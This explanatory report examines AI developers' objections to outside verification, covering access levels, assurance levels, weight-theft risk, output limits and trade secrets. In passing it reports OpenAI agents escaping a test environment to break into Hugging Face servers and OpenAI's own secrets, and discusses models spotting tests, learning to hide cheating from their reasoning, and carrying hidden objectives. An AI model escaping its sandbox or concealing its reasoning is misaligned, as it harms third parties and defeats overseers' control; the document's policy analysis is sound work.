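# AI developers' objections to outside verification: security, secrecy, cost and delay

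## What outside verification asks a developer to reveal

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, make claims about the safety of their models. They may claim that a model will not help an attacker, that staff tested it properly before release, or that it is secure against theft. In outside verification, people whom the developer does not employ or direct check such claims, using evidence that the developer does not fully control. A person or organisation that does this work is called an evaluator here, even if the contract says auditor, assessor or tester.

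Researchers have proposed methods of outside verification since 2020, and developers have raised objections about security, secrecy, cost and delay. In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies promised much more than before. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable models, have begun to receive "employee-like access" at the company. Evaluators who work inside a company for a long period with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Much of the dispute is now about how much evaluators will see, which depends on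 what it takes to check a given claim.

### Claims that an outsider can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. Under this definition, some finding must be able to count against a claim, but the claim need not be established with certainty.

An outside evaluator with access to the model can check the claim "In three weeks of testing, this model could not reliably help with a novel cyberattack" by giving the model the tasks. Nobody outside the company can check "We will act in line with society's interests", which paraphrases an example from a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. Probably nobody inside can either, because people could dispute any finding's relevance. "Our model is safe" has the same problem to a lesser degree. As the report notes, narrow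 properties are easier to verify than general ones, and the general ones are usually what the public cares about.

Even a precise claim can be impossible to check from outside. If a developer says "we have trained no powerful model that we have not disclosed", people inside the company know whether that is true, but an outsider who can only talk to the released model has no way to find out. Access matters most for claims of this kind, and so do developers' objections to granting it.

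Engineers in aviation and nuclear power split a broad claim, such as that a power plant is safe, into smaller claims and tie each one to evidence by an explicit argument. A documented argument of this kind about safety is called a safety case. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, proposes a similar approach to embedded evaluation. Under the design in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators would verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The more specific the claim, the easier it is to identify which documents, logs or parts of the model an evaluator needs and which the developer can keep back.

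### The ten mechanisms of 2020

The 2020 report, whose lead author then worked at OpenAI, recommended ten mechanisms for making claims checkable. They differ greatly in what they would reveal.

Four concern institutions:

- Third-party auditing: an outside auditor sees private material, which may include commercial secrets, personal data and systems open to misuse.
- Red team exercises: people who attack a system as an adversary would learn its weaknesses, and if several companies pool the work, competitors may learn them too.
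- Bias and safety bounties: strangers earn money for reporting flaws, so the developer's mistakes become known to whoever finds them.
- Sharing of AI incidents: the developer discloses its own failures and bears the embarrassment, while everyone else gets the lesson.

Three concern software:

- Audit trails: logs of code changes, training runs and outputs show how the developer built and ran the system.
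- Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs: an outsider who applies these methods will often need to see the model's internals.
- Privacy-preserving machine learning: these techniques limit who can see the data or the model during a computation, so they reduce exposure.

Three concern hardware:

- Secure hardware: protected areas of a processor can shield a model or its data from theft, which again reduces exposure.
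- High-precision compute measurement: a detailed account of the computing behind a project reveals how the company spends its resources, and may bring unreported projects to light.
- Computing support for academia: government money for university computing opens no company files, but it helps academics replicate and stress-test commercial systems.

The secrecy objection barely applies to three of the ten mechanisms (privacy-preserving techniques, secure hardware and academic computing). It applies most to auditing, audit trails, interpretability and compute measurement. Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse were "justifiable". They saw a problem where those concerns give a company an incentive to evade scrutiny, and proposed letting auditors see the private material under secure conditions.

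### Access to the model

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Access ranges from typing questions into the model to inspecting everything inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that range into three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and sees its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version without safety training or switch off the filters that block harmful requests. The evaluator can then find many dangerous capabilities and estimate how much the safeguards suppress them, but cannot confidently claim that a capability is absent, because no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

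Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Probabilities give better estimates than repeated sampling of how often a model would do something. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

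White-box access gives an evaluator access to all of a model's internals, including its weights. The evaluator can alter the model's internal states, look for representations linked to lying, and run attacks that depend on knowing how the model computes its answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, either by offering some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers or by having the evaluator work on site.

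These labels are not standard, so two parties could agree to "grey-box access" and mean different things. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat such information separately. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having a deployed system's logs and prompts but no view of the model's internals.

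*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary query access did not. The paper's own experiments gave more mixed results on how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

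The results depended on the task. For measuring the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, queries and auditor size mattered more than access. For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the hidden layers gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the purpose, so their numbers should not be applied to frontier models. But the experiments suggest that even when a developer has a good reason to refuse white-box access, auditors may still be able to do plenty of useful checking.

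### Access to staff, records and computing infrastructure

An evaluator with complete access to one model still cannot see most of the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what evaluators miss when they test only the final version shortly before release. A model may do harm while the company uses it internally, long before the public gets it. Many risks depend on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

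*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that the flagship product has good controls but miss an internal tool with wider permissions and poor controls. To rule out such errors, evaluators need access to staff, documents and computer systems.

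Interviews with staff show how decisions are made in practice, who answers for them, and whether people take shortcuts that the written policy forbids. With records such as release checklists, decision logs and internal test results, an evaluator can also determine whether the company followed its own rules for a particular release and whether it published only the flattering results. The least informative substitute for these records is a yes-or-no assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR such an assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

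Access to computing infrastructure helps evaluators check the claims that are hardest to verify. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, so an evaluator who can account for how the company used its chips might notice an undisclosed training run. Inspecting the infrastructure also shows how well the company protects the model's weights, which talking to the model would not reveal. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to examine training, deployment, oversight, operations, safeguards, the systems themselves and any serious incidents.

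### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues combined these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What an audit can detect | What it would miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly black-box access and a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
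| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, interviews, decision records and computing records, for months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, over several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or wide collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
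| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommended that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, the only level feasible when it was written, and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. According to the paper, AAL-2 still needed investment in standard methods and in protocols for protecting intellectual property, which are more organisational than scientific problems. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has some features of AAL-2 and perhaps of AAL-3, but "employee-like" access for one team falls far short of authority to examine any system or decision over several years.

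### Five objections and four questions

Developers' objections to access of this depth come down to five:

- Stolen weights: every additional person, device or connection that can reach a model's internals gives a thief another way to copy it.
- Lost trade secrets: an evaluator who learns how a company builds its models may pass that knowledge to a competitor, deliberately or by accident.
- Spread of hazardous information: test transcripts and details of safeguards could help someone build a weapon or get round the protections.
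- Cost: verification takes money, computing and the time of staff whom the company needs elsewhere.
- Delay: a company that waits for an evaluator before releasing a model may lose ground to one that does not wait.

A developer that objects on grounds of trade secrets or hazardous information may be objecting to showing the information to an evaluator or to making it public. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It gives this as its reason for showing the material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and conclusions. A good reason to keep information from the public can therefore also be a reason for outside verification.

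In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The inquiry that followed involved both kinds of secrecy. Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, which limited what they could find out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before others read it, which limited what the public could learn about the findings.

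Four questions help to sort the stronger objections from the weaker ones.

1. Is the harm real? A harm can be conceivable without being likely or large. Hurel and colleagues, in work that Google supported, describe the security risks of evaluator access as "poorly mapped". Their own severity ratings are indicative ones that they developed in expert workshops, so records of actual incidents deserve a good deal of weight.

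2. Does verification cause the harm, or would it exist anyway? Ordinary paying customers can already use a model's public interface to infer some of its characteristics, extract training data or train a rival model on its outputs. What counts against verification is the risk that evaluators add to this.

3. Can safeguards reduce the harm at an acceptable cost? Charnock and colleagues think that they probably can, and point to on-site work, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements in other industries. If they are right, the objection supports conditions on access and does not support refusal. The safeguards themselves take staff time, however, so an answer to the security objection can make the cost objection worse.

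4. Does the developer accept the same exposure when it has a commercial reason to? Companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers, whom they hire to break into their systems, as Brundage and colleagues observe. This does not prove the exposure harmless, since a company may reasonably run a risk for a large sale that it would not run for a safety review. It does make it hard to maintain that no terms could ever be safe enough.

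## Could outside access lead to stolen model weights?

Developers who raise the security objection rely on four premises:

- A frontier model's weights are worth a great deal to a thief.
- Weights are a file, and whoever can read the file can copy it.
- Each additional person or system with access makes theft more likely.
- A developer cannot undo a theft.

If all four hold, a developer has a good reason to stop evaluators from reading the weights. That reason applies to other kinds of access only if they could also help someone steal the weights.

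### Why thieves would want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research institute RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It gives strong evidence that weights are valuable. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training. The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to infer that from the weights. The thief can then run the model without filters that block harmful requests, and without an account that someone could suspend.

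Model weights eventually lose this value. RAND sees no point in protecting particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. An unpublished model probably also loses value once anyone can download an equally good one. Theft would therefore do the most harm shortly before or after a release, which is also when evaluators most want access.

Weights are easier to guard than many other secrets because they take up terabytes and most people who work with a model need to run it but don't need to read the weights themselves. Someone who can only query the model has almost no way to copy its weights.

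Theft of model weights is permanent because a developer cannot recall a file from other people's computers. But if the wrong person gains access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, the developer can close the account if it notices.

### How much risk an evaluator adds

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Thieves might exploit a software flaw, trick an employee into giving up a password, find a forgotten copy on a less secure server, tamper with a supplier's code, or bribe someone. Most of these routes exist even at a company that has never given an outside evaluator access.

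Theft through vendors with access to a company's information is the route closest to the security objection. One of RAND's examples is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential to compromise tens of millions of background-check records. Evaluators also increase the risk from some of the other routes, because there are more laptops to steal and more people to bribe or deceive.

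How much outside evaluators add to the risk of theft depends on how many people already have access to the weights. If each person with access has the same small chance of causing a theft in a given year, adding five evaluators to a group of 100 raises the total risk by about 5%, while adding them to a group of ten raises it by about 50%. A developer that has already cut access to a handful of staff therefore has a better case for refusing outsiders than one that gives access to hundreds of employees. RAND's experts disagreed about the right number. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

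The assumption of equal risk may understate the risk that evaluators add, because an attacker needs only one weak point and a small nonprofit's network could be much less secure than a large AI company's. Much of this extra risk disappears if evaluators use the developer's machines on the developer's premises.

Outsiders can also make theft less likely. RAND describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that an accredited outside organisation review the system and try to break in. At SL3, which should withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, an elite outside team receives the system's code, its design and an employee's credentials. The team can ask for further access if it helps them test another part of the system. Safety evaluators do different work, and not all of them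 would find security holes, but RAND's approach suggests that giving outsiders deep access isn't always a net loss for security.

### Which kinds of access experts rate as dangerous

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a detailed attempt to match evaluators' access with security risks. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google, which supported the project, is a developer and so has an interest in how dangerous outside access looks, though the participating evaluators had the opposite interest. The work covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators.

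The group settled on seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: an attacker obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: an attacker alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor.
- Jailbreaks and other safety bypasses: an attacker gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
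- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an evaluator's password or other means of logging in.
- Access persistence: an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended, and an attacker uses it.

An eighth column in their matrix covers weaponisation, the use of a model to do harm in the real world. They treat weaponisation as an outcome of the other risks.

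A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without the access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings therefore describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is.

| Type of access | Rating for model theft | Support cited for the theft rating | Highest rating for other risks |
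|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Research on copying models through their interfaces | High: jailbreaks |
| Reading model internals | High | RAND's study of weight security | High: accidental exposure |
| Changing model internals | Medium | An article on malicious language models | High: manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, persistence |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | Not rated | Not applicable | Medium: several |
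| Training data | Not rated | Not applicable | High: capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Not applicable | High: accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections around the model | Not rated | Not applicable | High: persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | None | High: credential compromise, persistence |

Reading a model's internals is the only kind of access rated high for theft risk. Overall, Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the internals most dangerous, because someone who can change them could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They consider ordinary questions and test results least dangerous. Asking questions is rated medium for theft risk, but that is a weak reason to deny evaluators this access, since paying customers can try to steal a model the same way.

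The evidence behind the ratings is strongest for jailbreaks and manipulation, where researchers have published working demonstrations. The matrix cites no sources for credential compromise or access persistence, so those ratings rest on the judgement of workshop participants. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples need not involve evaluators. Most of the examples do not involve evaluators, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA is the only one in which outside researchers received a developer's model.

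### Leaks and breaches so far

In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and weak protections. A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Citing both cases, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

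These are the best examples for the security objection, because weights did escape after a developer gave outsiders a model. But the researchers given access to LLaMA received the files themselves. An evaluator who works through an interface or on the developer's premises never holds a copy. The LLaMA case is a strong argument against sending weights to many recipients, but a much weaker one against the access that evaluators now ask for.

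A case from April 2026 is closer to present arrangements. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, but members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. According to Fortune (2026), those details concerned Anthropic's past practices, which let the group guess the model's location. Fortune added that the group reportedly still had access.

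Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. An anonymous source claimed the group could also access other unreleased models. The reports do not mention anyone copying weights, and the group reportedly avoided using the model for cyberattacks.

This incident partly supports the objection, because the credentials came from the evaluation side and strangers used a model that the company had withheld as dangerous. But it is doubtful that the contractor counts as an independent evaluator. Anthropic called it a vendor, which suggests that it worked on the company's instructions. A developer that refuses all outside verification but hires such contractors would face the same danger.

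Hurel and colleagues recommend several controls relevant to cases like this, including hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, monitoring for unusual activity, and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. If the contractor's employee shared the access willingly, a hardware key might not have helped much, but monitoring had a better chance of exposing the group.

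Other secrets have left or come close to leaving by routes that have nothing to do with evaluation:

- Staff: in 2025 US prosecutors brought new charges against a former Google employee, whom they accused of stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers.
- Contractors: in the same year, *Business Insider* reported that a contractor had left an open folder online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the report found no evidence of malicious use.
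- Suppliers: also in 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of customer data from other companies' Salesforce accounts.
- The models themselves: Hugging Face reported the attack by OpenAI's agents on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged it days later, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, recount. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets there, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

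None of these incidents involved an evaluator with restricted access copying a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because few evaluators have ever had deep access and, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose little about incidents of any kind. Still, the record gives no reason to think that evaluators are more dangerous than employees, customers or suppliers, whose risks developers accept as part of doing business.

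Developers manage the risk from suppliers by contract. Under OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, a subcontractor must name everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts. It must verify their identities, check their backgrounds for the previous seven years where the law allows, and report any security incident within 24 hours. OpenAI may inspect the subcontractor's facilities until a year after the agreement ends. These measures show that OpenAI already has terms for outsiders who enter its systems. But the document does not say whether subcontractors ever see weights, so it is unclear from these terms whether OpenAI would accept that exposure for commercial reasons.

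One of those terms bars staff on a project from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. The rule makes sense for a supplier, but an organisation that tests models from several companies could hardly operate under it without routine exemptions.

### What a limit on outgoing data protects

Because model weights are so large, a developer can help protect them by limiting how much data evaluators can send out while they work with the model. This defence doesn't work for most other secrets.

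If a model has a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, they take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out over a connection that carries 10 megabits per second would take a little more than nine days. A million test transcripts of 10 kilobytes each come to 10 gigabytes, a hundredth as much, and copying them out would take about two and a quarter hours.

A security team that is monitoring the connection could notice a nine-day transfer before it finishes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection removes that protection because it can transfer the weights in about 13 minutes. RAND therefore suggests much tighter limits on output from people who run their own code on a server that holds the weights. For example, their combined output should stay below 1% of the size of the weights per year. One server in RAND's examples may send out only 400 kilobytes per hour.

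| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| All the weights, at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the half-byte version | 125 gigabytes | 28 hours | 36 years |
| A million transcripts | 10 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 2.9 years |
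| One transcript | 10 kilobytes | 8 thousandths of a second | 90 seconds |
| An encryption key of 256 bits | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.3 seconds |

The half-byte rows matter because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Models still work decently with only 4 bits per weight. In many large models, different parts specialise in different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size.

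The number of accounts also affects how quickly a model could be stolen. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 40 years to copy the half-byte version of the example model, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months.

If outbound data were capped at 1% of the weights' size per year, the full weights would take a century to leave, but evaluators could still take out a million transcripts every year. They can also keep most of their raw data on the developer's servers and take only the results. Some of RAND's experts called limits on outbound data incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

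Even a limit on outgoing data that works perfectly protects little besides the weights. The most restricted connection in the table could still carry a transcript with instructions for a weapon, or a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. Ideas can also leak without a network connection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that people can pass on some of the techniques that improve AI systems in a brief conversation, or pick them up from a screen. A limit also would not have stopped the forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview where it was. The limit has to cover every way out, including hard disks that people could carry out by hand. At SL4, the level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, RAND wants hardware to enforce a limit across all connections and bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area.

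### Checks that need the weights

The usual reply to the security objection is that most checks, from capability tests to staff interviews, need no copy of the weights. Developers have also distinguished between giving access to a model and handing over its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a company, apparently OpenAI, as saying that it gives third parties access through an interface so that the weights remain under control.

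For work on the internals, RAND describes three arrangements that would let authorised people use the weights while making theft difficult:

- They call a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed, for example one that runs the model and another that returns the information needed to train it further.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits its total output.
- They work without restrictions on a computer that is cut off from every network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

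However, the deepest checks do not fit easily into these arrangements. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that analyses based on outputs alone can misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour, and that rigorous audits may need white-box access. Yet much of the popular software for studying a model's internals assumes full access to the weights, and RAND notes that it meets none of the three conditions. Restricting this software to safe functions is hard. If a function returns one weight at a time, someone who calls it often enough can collect them all. A function that measures the model's error by any formula the user supplies can also be used to extract the weights.

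The objection is therefore strong for work of this kind, and a developer can reasonably insist on an isolated room or specially built tools. Refusing the work altogether is harder to justify. At SL3, RAND would allow up to 100 people to run their own code under output limits, up to 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. It would bar third-party services from the weights at that level, but a developer could count a few embedded evaluators among the 50 and give them the same screening and monitoring as its staff. The conflict is sharper at SL4, where RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights or the protected area around them. A company that adopted this rule to keep out foreign intelligence services would have to make an exception for evaluators or have its own staff run the deepest checks for them.

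## Trade secrets and what an evaluator may see

Since limits on outgoing data do little to protect ideas, developers guard their methods with secrecy, contracts and trade-secret law.

### What the law protects

In the United States, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out by legitimate means, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. PPC Land, a news site that covered a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes the California and federal versions of this test, which differ only slightly.

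Trade secret law forbids obtaining a secret by theft, bribery or similar means. It also forbids anyone who owes the owner a duty of confidence from using or disclosing it without permission. It does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently, or from studying a product to see how it works.

Showing a trade secret to an outsider does not normally end its protection if the outsider is bound by a properly drafted confidentiality agreement. The agreement also helps the owner prove that it took reasonable steps to keep the secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that an owner loses this property by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. A developer would therefore endanger its rights by publishing a method or by letting an evaluator see it without a contract. The more serious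 worry is that an evaluator could break the agreement and the developer might never find out.

### What developers guard

Developers keep many kinds of information secret, and their value to a competitor often differs from their value to someone judging risk. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Information | Value to a competitor | Use in judging risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Very high | High for some questions, such as what behaviour the training rewarded |
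| Training data | High | High for tampering, harmful content and leaked test questions |
| Architecture | High | Usually low |
| System prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) | Low to medium, since users often extract them | Medium |
| Hidden reasoning | High, as training material | High |
| Internal test results | Low to medium | Very high |

Architecture is the easiest trade secret to withhold from an evaluator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that tests of a system's outputs do not depend on its inner workings. It recommends the access these tests need as the minimum for any audit, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access.

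Background information often makes tests better, though. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that an evaluator who knows how a developer trained its model can look for the effects of shortcuts. If the people who supplied training examples were unrepresentative, for instance, the model may have picked up particular social biases. Researchers with access to widely used datasets have found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Internal test results show an evaluator what the company has already tried, and its code can save weeks or months of work getting fine-tuning to run well.

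Much of what evaluators ask for has little commercial value. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts company information into four kinds: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information includes organisation charts and safety policies, and operational information includes interviews and incident records. A competitor would learn little from most of this about building a better model. Technical information, such as code and logs, supports better assurance but carries more security risk.

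The hardest cases involve facts that matter greatly to both competitors and evaluators, such as whether a developer rewarded or punished a model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of deception. If training punished a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. An evaluator needs to rule this out before treating innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence. But what a developer rewards, and at what stage, is central to how it makes a capable model.

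The developer could assure the evaluator that it did not train on the model's reasoning. That would reveal almost nothing, but the developer could be honestly mistaken. Perhaps a program that was supposed to grade only the answers was also given the reasoning. To catch such an error, someone has to read the code that computes the rewards, which would show them part of the developer's training method.

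Testing outputs would probably not settle the question. This counts against Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying over the EU's AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Knowledge that an evaluator cannot give back

An evaluator who reads the reward code might later take a job at a rival. The developer can revoke the evaluator's account or recover their laptop, but it cannot make them forget a method. Even an evaluator acting in good faith could reveal what they learned, because they may not remember where the idea came from. Knowing that one approach works and another fails could save the new employer months of experiments.

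If the rival then adopts the method, the original developer will struggle to prove misuse. The rival can say that its own researchers came up with the method independently, which the law allows, and if someone passed on the secret in conversation, there may be no record. To sue, the developer would have to describe the secret to a court and to the rival's lawyers. Even if the developer won, a small nonprofit evaluator could not pay for the loss.

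Contracts that bar evaluators from working for rivals only partly protect trade secrets. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An evaluator may also work for several developers at once, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that shared auditors can raise concerns about information leaking between companies.

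This objection is better than the claim that confidential access ends a trade secret's legal protection. It is also hard to test, because the harm is so difficult to detect that a lack of known cases would be weak evidence against it.

Besides restricted interfaces and on-site work, Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. Evaluators would accept confidentiality terms, training in handling sensitive material and rules against conflicts of interest, with penalties for violations.

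They argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to that from the developer's own employees. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

As with stolen weights, the added risk depends on how many people already have access. If 300 employees know a method and 5% of them join rivals each year, 15 people a year take it to competitors. One evaluator joining a rival every two years would increase that number by about 3%, though an evaluator who has seen several companies' methods may know more than a typical employee.

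Casper and colleagues also concede that, without outside legal structures, it is unclear whether developers could give auditors the same incentives to protect information as they give staff. Employees may have salary, shares and promotion at stake, but an independent evaluator should receive none of these from the developer because they would compromise the evaluator's judgement.

Brundage and colleagues propose some measures to address this gap. Developers could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or split the work so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors could face professional sanctions for mishandling information. People moving between AI companies and auditing organisations would observe a cooling-off period, but recent employees could still work on audits in narrow technical roles if a long wait would exclude too many of the field's few experts.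 An AI system might summarise information too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

### Financial auditors, buyers and penetration testers

The comparisons that Brundage and colleagues draw with these three groups work well for documents, but less well when the secret is an idea.

A financial auditor may learn a company's profits before the public does. That information stops being secret when the company publishes its accounts, and anyone who trades on it before then leaves a record that regulators can find. US auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for them. AI evaluators have no equivalent body, and a training method can remain valuable for much longer than a quarterly result.

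Penetration testers learn how to break into a company's systems. Once the company fixes the holes, most of that knowledge is worthless to an attacker. But an AI developer can make a leaked method worthless only by finding a better one.

The strongest comparison is with a prospective buyer, who may be a direct competitor and may need to understand the seller's technology before agreeing on a price. Companies therefore use "clean teams", whose members see the confidential material but stay out of business decisions where they could use it. If the sale falls through, the team still remembers what it saw. Many sellers take this risk, but they do so for the chance of a large payment.

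An evaluator that builds no models poses less risk to a trade secret than a competitor reviewing a company it may buy, at least until one of the evaluator's staff joins a rival developer. Cooling-off periods are the closest equivalent to the clean teams used in mergers, since they keep people who know a secret away from decisions in which they could use it. They help only while the method is ahead of what rivals know, and that may not be long in a field that moves this fast. The comparisons support giving a few people access to even valuable methods when a safety question requires it, but not routine access to the full training recipe.

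### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Competitors can train their own models on some of what developers hide. In distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns something from the stronger model's final answers, but it learns much more from the written reasoning, because that shows each step towards the answer. A rival can copy part of an ability this way without learning how the original developer produced it.

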